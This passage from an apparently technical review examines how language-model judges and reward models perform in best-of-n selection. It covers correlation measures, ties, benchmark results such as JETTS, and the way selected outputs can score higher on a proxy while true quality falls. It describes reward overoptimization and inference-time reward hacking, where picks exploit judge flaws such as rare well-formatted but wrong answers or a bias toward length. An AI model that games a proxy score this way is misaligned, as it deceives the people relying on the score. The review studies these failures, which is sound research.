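On the same tasks, Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often, from 1.5% of them for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, about 7% of its accepted programs are wrong. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, the figure is about 3% even if 31% of its wrong programs pass. (Both figures assume that every right program passes.)

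A ceiling does not measure the harm from a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. With a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free, and for some weak models with high penalties it was zero.

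Taking a majority vote among several judges raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the share of right answers accepted by a larger factor than the share of wrong answers accepted. Iyengar tested majority voting with verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote usually accepted them too. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the vote cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised the success rate by 3.3 points at n = 16.

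If the judge gives scores and the system picks the highest, the limit on accuracy at large n is the precision among the very highest-scoring answers, which can be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted answers. On MATH-500, picking by a score that combined many weak verifiers gave a right answer 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On GPQA, picking by the same score gave a right answer about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single accept-or-reject call.

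### Overall and within-prompt correlation

The r in the normal model is a correlation among responses to the same prompt. Evaluations of judges more often report an overall correlation, which pools the responses to all prompts. Landesberg's study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. The prompted judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27.

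The overall correlation is higher because it also reflects how well a judge recognises that some prompts get better responses than others. Suppose the manager of the flats asks the chatbot for the note about the water and then for next week's lottery numbers. Every response to the second request will be useless, and almost any judge will score them all below the notes. This raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between the notes.

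In Landesberg's data, differences between prompt averages made up 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance in reference scores. Differences among responses to the same prompt made up the other 26% and 19%. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the within-prompt correlation:

overall = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within

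The weights are about 0.77 for agreement about prompts and 0.22 for the within-prompt correlation. A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 contributes only 0.06 to the total of 0.47, and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. With the same agreement about prompts, the overall correlation would still be 0.41 if the judge's scores were unrelated to quality within each prompt, and it would rise to only 0.63 if the within-prompt correlation were perfect.

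The normal model predicts a recovery of 27%, but the observed recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best candidate on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. The gap between predicted and observed recovery is probably real, since the 95% interval for the correlation, 0.234 to 0.297, lies just above the interval for recovery. Landesberg attributes the gap to tied scores, extreme values that don't follow a normal distribution, and noise that varies with quality, but did not measure how much each contributes.

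The same study compared five other prompted judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

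Recovery is within about six points of the normal model's prediction for every judge, which is surprisingly close given how many scores are tied. The model also predicted recovery well on 512 mathematics problems from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, where answers are either right or wrong. The within-prompt correlation there was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. Only 30% of the variance in correctness on those problems was between prompts, so the overall correlation, 0.38, was closer to the within-prompt correlation.

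The prediction failed in a small pilot that was closer to ordinary best-of-n selection because one model wrote all four responses to each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, but its recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so this could easily be bad luck. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The accompanying table of thresholds is less convincing, since it lists 0.17 as enough for 25% recovery, and the main judge recovered less than that with a correlation of 0.27.

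Rescaling the scores can improve the overall correlation without improving the picks. Landesberg fitted a curve that converted each judge's scores into predicted reference scores while keeping their order. On average, this raised the overall correlation by 23% and lowered recovery by 0.3 points. An order-preserving change can't alter which response has the highest score, except by creating or breaking ties.

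Overall agreement is still useful for comparing whole systems, because errors on individual responses average out over thousands of prompts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used raw scores from GPT-4.1-nano, a small and inexpensive model, to rank five systems on nearly 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The scores put pairs of systems in the right order 90.9% of the time. Four of the ten pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful system.

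### Ties and comparisons in pairs

When a judge gives two responses the same score, the choice between them is random. Landesberg's main judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and it tied on about 67% of pairs, compared with 16% for the reference scores. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score for 99% of prompts.

Twenty levels would be enough if the judge used them evenly. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. But scores bunch together. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found that 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 in a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data. On 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, the judge gave both responses the same score 86% of the time when they came from the same model with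 the same instructions, but 10% of the time when one was deliberately unhelpful. Best-of-n selection normally draws all its candidates from one policy, where ties are most common.

Landesberg also rounded the main judge's scores to 20 levels, found that recovery didn't change, and concluded that coarse scoring was not the whole problem. This is weak evidence because the scores already had only about 20 distinct values, so rounding could change little.

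Showing the judge two responses at once and asking which is better forces it to distinguish them. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced Landesberg's tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Most of the improvement came from pairs whose separate scores had tied. When one response in such a pair had a higher reference score, the judge picked it 78.5% of the time in the direct comparison, so it could often tell apart responses that it had scored the same.

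The 61.2% figure overstates the recovery to expect in use. Choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs were controls that paired an ordinary response with a deliberately unhelpful one, which nearly any judge gets right. The controls probably don't explain the improvement, however, because they raise the figures for both methods. Both recovery figures equal twice the accuracy minus one, counting ties as half right, as they would if every pair counted equally. On that basis, if both methods got every control right, removing the controls would leave about 58% for direct comparison and 15% for separate scores.

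Easy candidates can distort a test much more when recovery depends on the size of the quality differences. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful response to the main benchmark, the same judge's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and its overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, even though the judge was no better at choosing among the four ordinary responses.

In a stricter audit with best-of-4 selection, the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. Direct comparison did worse than separate scores. For GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and judging by the interval in the main study, each recovery figure could be off by 15 points or more. The audit therefore doesn't establish that comparisons are worse,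 but it also doesn't support the large gain on matched pairs. An earlier best-of-4 analysis had shown a rise from 20.7% to 51.3%, but all six comparisons were available for only 0.02% of its prompts.

Averaging over a judge's possible scores can reduce ties without asking for a direct verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores, weighted by these probabilities. If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 7, both would normally get an 8. Averaging gives 8.4 and 7.9. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, ordinary scores tied on 27% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at telling successful attempts from failed ones rose from 73.1% to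 77.5% when Kwok and colleagues used the probabilities of 20 scores instead of one.

Averaging repeated scores of the same response has a similar effect. Landesberg found that averaging five scores per response cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking a tie helps only to the extent that the judge's scores reflect which response is better.

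### Where the reference scores came from

Landesberg's reference scores came from GPT-5, not from the human votes that Chatbot Arena is known for. GPT-5 had scored every response from 0 to 100 in the dataset that Landesberg and Narayan built. A recovery of 21% therefore means 21% of the possible improvement in GPT-5's scores, and people might have ranked the candidates differently. GPT-5.2's high recovery may also be partly due to its similarity to GPT-5.

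GPT-5 scored each response only once, at a temperature of 1, so a second round would have produced somewhat different scores. Only 19% of the variance in the reference scores lies within prompts, and some of that is noise. If half of that within-prompt variance were noise, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 with the single scores would correspond to a correlation of about 0.38 with GPT-5's average scores over many rounds.

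It is also unclear which model was the main judge. Landesberg names GPT-5 at temperature 0, but Landesberg and Narayan wrote that GPT-5 did not offer temperature 0 when they ran their experiments, and their own judge was GPT-4.1-nano. If GPT-5 supplied both the judge scores and the reference scores, the low correlation would largely reflect inconsistency in GPT-5's own scoring. If GPT-4.1-nano supplied the judge scores, the test on matched pairs may have compared a small model's scores with the choices of a much stronger model, which had also supplied the reference scores.

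Some of Landesberg's other results fit the second explanation better. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores in the 40-prompt audit, compared with 21.0% in the main study. In another test, with GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano's overall correlation (0.49) and within-prompt correlation (0.29) were almost the same as the main judge's, but it recovered only 2%. These results don't settle which explanation is right. The gap between overall and within-prompt agreement exists whichever model produced the scores, but the 21% is not a reliable estimate of how well GPT-5 selects.

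## What selection tests have found about language-model judges

JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling), a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, is the broadest selection test of language-model judges. It covers enough judges, policies and tasks to show how the results depend on each. Its models date from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what current judges can do. Only some of its patterns have held up in later tests.

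### The JETTS reranking results

The ten judges were language models fine-tuned for judging, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The eight policies, which wrote the responses, had 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. The test used three sets of mathematics problems, three of programming tasks and two of instruction-following prompts. Four general-purpose policies answered all of them, two mathematics models answered only the mathematics problems, and two coding models answered only the programming tasks. For each prompt, the policy wrote one greedy response and nine sampled ones, and the judge chose among these ten responses.

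The scores below are normalized helpfulness, the share of the gap between greedy decoding and perfect selection that the judge closes. Each is an average over 44 combinations of policy and problem set.

| Judge | Parameters | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge | 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 27B | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic | 8B | 0.039 |
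| SFR-Judge | 8B | 0.035 |
| SFR-Judge | 12B | 0.013 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus 2 | 8×7B | −0.079 |
| Prometheus 2 | 7B | −0.107 |
| Themis | 8B | −0.149 |
| Random choice | – | −0.193 |

A negative score means that the judge's picks were worse than the greedy responses, not that the judge ranked responses backwards. Every judge beat random choice, which scores −0.193 because sampled responses were usually worse than greedy ones. Recovery is roughly 16% for greedy decoding, 31% for the best judge and 7% for the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus.

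The two best judges outperformed the best reward model but used much more computation. They compared all 45 pairs of responses in both orders, which takes 90 calls to a 70-billion-parameter model for each prompt, while the reward model scored each response once.

### Differences between domains

On average, the judges were most helpful in instruction following, somewhat helpful in mathematics and mostly harmful in code.

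The instruction-following result is uncertain because it differed between the two sets of prompts. The judges helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides whether a response is better than one of its own, but not on average on IFEval, where a program checks whether the response obeyed instructions such as a length limit. Perhaps the judges could recognise a generally good answer but overlooked particular requirements. They may also have shared some of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. A preference for longer responses doesn't explain the gain by itself, since the gain remained when Zhou and colleagues adjusted the win rate for length.

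In mathematics, comparing answers in pairs helped on GSM8K and on the hardest problems of MATH, but not on CHAMP, a smaller set of competition problems. Even where judges helped, majority vote was hard to beat. On MATH, the 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.7% to 36.7%, compared with 33.1% for majority vote. With the much stronger Qwen 2.5 72B, the same judge reached 68.2% and majority vote 69.3%. Majority vote requires no judge, so most of these judges were not worth running on problems with a short final answer.

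The problem with code is clearest on BigCodeBench, the largest programming set. Llama 3.1 70B's greedy programs were correct on 45.4% of tasks, and a random choice from the ten candidate programs was correct on 41.9%. None of the nine judges that could compare pairs got above 43.6%, although at least one of the ten programs was correct on 62.6% of tasks. Prompts written specifically for judging code didn't close the gap, and fine-tuning for judging may have widened it. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to act as a judge, did about as well as greedy decoding overall. Fine-tuned judges of similar size did clearly better than this prompted judge on instruction following and moderately better on mathematics, but often worse on code.

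### Weak judges and strong policies

Small judges could help large policies on AlpacaEval. When the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge chose among ten responses from Qwen 2.5 72B, the win rate rose from 52.0% with greedy decoding to 62.2%. Choosing one of the ten at random gave a win rate of 56.8%, so almost half of the gain came from sampling.

In mathematics, judges helped more when they were larger relative to the policy. Judges with about a tenth as many parameters as the policy had negative average helpfulness, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that such judges cannot guide stronger models. Their raw results are more mixed. The 8-billion-parameter versions of SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic both improved on Llama 3.1 70B's greedy answers on all three mathematics sets. On MATH, they raised its accuracy from 43.8% to 48.1% and 47.2% respectively, though majority vote reached 52.5%. With Qwen 2.5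 72B on CHAMP, all nine pairwise judges did worse than greedy decoding, including the three with 70 billion parameters. CHAMP has only 270 problems, so a lucky set of greedy answers could explain part of that result.

For code, the relative size of the judge made no difference. Average helpfulness was negative at every ratio.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory, separates some of the factors that a size ratio combines. It tested 15 general-purpose models, both as policies and as prompted judges that accept or reject an answer, on about 4,400 problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Judges recognised right answers more reliably on easy problems. Their success at catching wrong answers depended mainly on the policy, because strong policies made mistakes that were harder to spot. Iyengar's results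 with unit tests suggest the same.

A judge's own ability to solve the problems mattered most on problems of medium difficulty. When the model generating the answers was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes improved the results little more than Qwen 2.5 7B did. A strong judge was much more useful when the model generating the answers was weak. Filtering the answers with GPT-4o shrank the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B by about three quarters. These results measure the average accuracy of all the accepted answers, which is equivalent to choosing among them at random, so they don't show how well the same judges would pick a single best answer.

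### Comparing pairs and rating responses singly

Zhou and colleagues also had judges rate each response from 1 to 5, which takes 10 calls per prompt instead of 90. One version of the judging prompt asked for an overall rating, and another awarded one point for each of five criteria. Comparing pairs worked better on every problem set except MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks where all the methods did worse than greedy decoding. The difference could be large. When the 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge rated Llama 3.1 8B's MATH answers one at a time, it picked a correct answer 29.4% of the time, compared with 36.7% when it compared pairs.

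The main problem with the ratings was leniency. Judges often gave a large share of the ten responses a 4 or a 5, and the most lenient judges consistently gave all ten the same high rating. The final choice then depended largely on how ties happened to be broken, so the same ratings could produce anything from very poor picks to nearly perfect ones.

An example from Kwok and colleagues suggests that the five-point scale may be part of the problem. An agent made two attempts to speed up a slow database query. It checked that the new query gave the same results on the real database in the successful attempt, but not in the failed one. Given both attempts in one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each from 1 to 5. In 100 repetitions, it gave them the same rating 88 times and preferred the successful attempt 12 times. Averaging the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities, removed the ties and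 put the successful attempt ahead 69 times. With 20 levels, this rose to 77.

A judge can also select a candidate without comparing every pair. Kwok and colleagues designed a tournament that arranges the n candidates in a random ring, and the judge compares each one with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for either position tends to cancel out. The k candidates with the best results then serve as reference points, and the judge compares every candidate with each of them. This takes n + k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons in total. For 20 candidates and three reference points, that is 74, compared with 190 for all pairs.

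### Why RewardBench did not separate the judges

The two sizes of Skywork-Critic scored 0.039 and 0.177 in JETTS but were only about 4 points apart on RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to RewardBench pairing responses from different models, which a judge can tell apart by style. Ten responses from one model tend to look alike, so the judge has to find the step where one of them goes wrong.

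This is plausible, and it fits Sood's finding that a judge declared ties far more often between two ordinary responses from the same model than when one response was deliberately unhelpful. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test it by changing only the source of the responses. RewardBench was also nearly saturated, with top models scoring above 95%. When scores are that high, a few points can be a large share of the remaining errors. Even a judge that improves from 90% to 94% eliminates two fifths of its mistakes.

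Accuracy also varied little with model size in a test of cultural knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, judges had to pick the one suitable answer out of four in each of ten languages. The answers came from a pool of 24 models, and the unsuitable ones were written with references to the wrong culture. Qwen 2.5 32B chose correctly 71.7% of the time and the 72B version 72.7%. Larger and newer prompted judges did somewhat better, with 76.5% for Qwen3-235B and 75.9% for GPT-4.1, while the best reward model reached 73.0%. Judges did consistently well on safety questions and worst on questions about values, where a suitable answer is harder to define.

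### Newer judges

A later test on JETTS's own stored responses shows most clearly how dated its original results are. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on 2.5 million grading examples. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MATH, FARE-20B beat the 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge by 14 points and Skywork-Critic by 21. Its accuracy was therefore about 51%, compared with 53.5% for a perfect selector, and its helpfulness was about 0.9, compared with 0.42 for the best judge in the original study. FARE-8B roughly matched the older 70-billion-parameter judges in mathematics.

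Some of this improvement may be specific to the test. The training data included problems from MATH, and Llama 3.1 8B was one of the 12 models whose answers the judges were trained to grade. Xu and colleagues searched for overlapping text to keep test problems out of the training data, but the judge had still trained on the same kind of problem and the same policy's mistakes. The gains in code are harder to dismiss as specific to the test. FARE-20B also beat the older large judges by wide margins on difficult programming tasks, so the poor results in JETTS don't reflect a permanent limit. FARE-20B uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time, so parameter count looks like a weak predictor of performance across generations of judges. *JURIST* (2026) describes another small judge for choosing code, trained on the results of unit tests.

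Prompted judges can now improve the results of policies stronger than themselves. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among five attempts by the newer GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, with a ceiling of 92.1%, so the judge recovered about 38% of the possible gain. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the improvement amounts to about three tasks. An agent's record contains error messages and test output, which may make its mistakes easier to see than those in a short mathematical argument.

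For each of 500 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, the same judge chose among three attempts, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. It raised success from the three models' average of 76.1% to 78.2%, a recovery of about 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8%, so a user who knew which model was best would have gained only 1.4 points from running all three and judging the results. Zhang and colleagues tested two prompted judges on open-ended questions, and both chose better answers than a single sample in all 32 settings.

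### Judging research agents

Research agents search for information over many steps and write a long report with citations. Their work has no answer key, so Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, created cases in which the better candidate was known. They took an agent's record or report and had a language model insert one specific fault, such as an invented finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim, leaving the rest unchanged. Two people checked that the fault was present in the altered version and absent from the original. A prompted judge then scored each version separately and succeeded if the original scored higher.

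The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning faults, 54.5% of tool-use faults and 47.5% of report faults. GPT-5.4 scored 37.1%, 50.8% and 38.0%. These figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because a tie, where a judge gives both versions the same score, counts as a failure. If every failure behind the 47.5% were a tie, breaking ties at random would raise the figure to about 74%. Qwen3-32B's score of zero on reasoning faults may therefore mean that it tied the two versions almost every time, rather than that it preferred the faulty ones.

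Accuracy fell further when the judge had to give the original the highest score among four to seven faulty alternatives. The drop was larger for the agents' step-by-step records than for their reports. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that judge scores are less reliable for selecting among several candidates than for comparing two. But some drop is unavoidable because the original has to beat every alternative. The accuracy of random choice falls from 50% with one alternative to 20% with four and 12.5% with seven. A judge that preferred the original in 80% of pairs would rank it above all five alternatives only 33% of the time if its errors were independent. The result shows that accuracy on pairs overstates how often a judge finds the best candidate, but not that judges compare less accurately when there are more candidates.

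The test also differs from ordinary best-of-n selection because its candidates are copies that differ in one place. Fresh samples usually differ throughout, so the judge has more differences to compare. A wrong pick may also do little harm, because the chosen report can be nearly as good as the original.

Judges did much better when they scored only the altered step or passage. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. Someone choosing among real reports doesn't know where the faults are, so using this method would mean scoring every step of every candidate and finding a way to combine the scores.

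## When the judge's score rises and true quality falls

As n grows, the scores of the selected outputs can keep rising after their quality starts to fall. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they selected summaries with ROUGE, and Cobbe and colleagues saw it when a verifier ranked more than about 400 solutions. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this overoptimization.

### The founding experiment

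Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. Their policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model compared pairs of the policy's responses and always marked the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the judges under test, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

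The gold scores rose at first and then fell, while the judges' own scores kept rising. This pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for example, a judge with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" at n = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it picked a sentence about a tornado, which the judge scored much higher but which had a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

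### A law for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues did not plot quality against n itself. They plotted it against the distance between the distribution of picks and the policy's own distribution of responses. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of being the pick and its probability under the policy, then average over the picks. The result is zero if selection changes nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection,

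KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. Selection multiplies the probability of a response at u by n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over the selected responses. The formula therefore holds for any judge and any policy, as long as scores don't tie.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting policy followed

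R = d(a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the judge. The first term, a × d, is close to what the normal model predicts, because m(n) stays at about 1.3 times d from n = 4 to n = 60,000. The second term, b × d², is the part that eventually pulls quality down.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the original data.

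Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the quality of their picks held up better under heavy selection. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only two policy sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that policy size doesn't affect where the peak falls.

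### Where the peak lies

The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For a hypothetical judge with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 and the gain there is 1.25. For a worse judge with the same a and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 1.25 and the gain is 0.625.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain, b = 0.2 | Gain, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
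| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The better judge's curve peaks at d = 2.5, which takes an n of about 1,400. A test that stops at n = 16 would show quality still rising, and the tester could easily conclude that the curve has no peak. The worse judge's curve peaks at about n = 12, so even its fall would barely show in a pool of 16. By n = 1,400, the worse judge's picks are no better than random ones.

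Missing the peak doesn't always matter in practice. A peak at n = 1,400 doesn't affect someone who will only ever choose among 16 responses. The decline is also shallow for the better judge, whose picks at n = 60,000 are still about as good as those at n = 64. The peak matters more if the judge will later be used for stronger optimization than the test applied.

### Selection and reinforcement learning compared

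Gao and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against the same kind of reward models. The gold score rose and fell again, but a different formula fitted it better:

R = d(a − b × log d)

The values of a and b are specific to reinforcement learning, and the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't describe the very start of training.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to raise the gold score and to bring it down again. With best-of-n selection, KL grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy, and KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a policy may also add to KL without affecting either the proxy score or true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have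 optimized.

The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as selection, but its gold score peaked higher. In WebGPT, by contrast, human readers preferred the output of selection. The two findings don't contradict each other, because WebGPT used a different task, real human votes and only one level of selection.

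Adding a KL penalty let training reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but it didn't improve the gold score. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The experiment leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. If labellers reward answers that merely look right, the judge learns to do the same, and neither the judge's score nor the gold score would reveal it.

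### Why quality can fall

Random error in the proxy score isn't enough to make true quality fall. In the normal model, where the proxy score is true quality plus independent normal noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues show that the noise only makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score. If noise and quality have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of expected quality. They think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

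Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general condition. Let Q(u) be the average quality of responses at position u in the judge's ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 the top. The selection curve is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

They prove that V can turn down only if Q turns down somewhere. As n grows, the weights shift towards the top of the ranking. At n = 64, about half of all picks come from the top 1% of responses, while a judge's average accuracy depends mostly on the other 99%.

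Suppose the manager's ordinary notes about the water have an average quality of 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with quality. Suppose also that one note in a thousand is beautifully laid out but gives the wrong day. Such a note has a quality of 2, but the judge scores it above every ordinary note.

| n | Chance that the n notes include a flawed one | Quality of pick, no flaw | Quality of pick, with flaw |
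|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 256 | 23% | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.9 | 4.2 |

Quality peaks around n = 45 and then falls sharply. Ordinary checks of the judge would barely reveal the flaw. If the judge scores the flawed notes four standard deviations above its average, its within-prompt correlation drops only from 0.40 to 0.38.

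Gui and colleagues prove that changing the quality of only the top fraction δ of the ranking can move the selection curve by at most n × δ times the range of possible quality. A flaw that affects one response in a thousand therefore has little effect until n is in the tens or hundreds, and testing on a pool of N responses cannot rule out flaws much rarer than one in N. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond n = N.

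In the simulations, the outcome depended on how often very large errors occurred. Quality kept rising with normally distributed errors and levelled off with Laplace errors, which are extreme more often. When errors are extreme even more often, quality must in theory eventually return to that of a random pick, because a very high score is then almost always due to a large error. In many simulations with such errors, quality began to fall by n = 512, but in some with milder errors it was still rising at that point.

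Even normally distributed errors can cause true quality to fall if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. In simulations with such errors, some judges' picks ended up worse than random choice. Rank accuracy reached 0.83 in one of the cases where quality fell, so a judge can look good on average and still have this fault.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the same idea for answers that are either right or wrong. Selection succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of score are normally distributed, and that wrong answers score lower on average but vary more. At small n the averages matter most, and accuracy rises. At large n the spread matters most, and accuracy falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up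 with the best right answer at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those for wrong answers.

Suppose two judges score right answers one point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers. For wrong answers, the standard deviation is 1.25 for the first judge and 1.5 for the second. Then n* is about 3,000 for the first judge and about 7 for the second, though the formula is crude at such a small n. An evaluation based on pairs would rate the judges almost equal, because the first scores a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time and the second 71%.

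### A judge with the wrong target

Quality can also fall without rare flaws or unusual noise. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a mathematical model in which the policy's answers are numbers and the judge scores each by its closeness to a target. The error keeps shrinking as n grows if the judge's target is near the true answer, but if the target is far enough off, the error is lowest at some finite n.

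For example, suppose the ideal note to the tenants is 110 words long, but the judge gives its highest score to a note of 130 words. The policy's notes average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 10. At n = 1, the average squared distance from the ideal length is 200. At n = 5, the picks average about 112 words and the average squared distance falls to about 47. As n increases further, the picks become too long, and the average squared distance rises to about 90 at n = 16 and approaches 400 as the picks approach 130 words.

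Halder and Pehlevan (ICML 2026) gave a looser condition that doesn't depend on this model. Some selection helps if better responses tend to score higher, but too much can hurt if the judge's scores vary more for bad responses than for good ones. Yano and colleagues found a similar condition for right and wrong answers.

Halder and Pehlevan also tested a prompted language model as the judge, which is rare in this literature. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems, and the best n was again finite. They describe the match with their theory as qualitative, so the experiment supports the general shape of the curve but not any particular peak.

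### The shapes a selection curve can take

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four shapes that the curve of true quality against n can take. The shape depends on how quality changes with score at the two ends of the judge's ranking.

| Shape | As scores rise at the bottom, quality | As scores rise at the top, quality |
|---|---|---|
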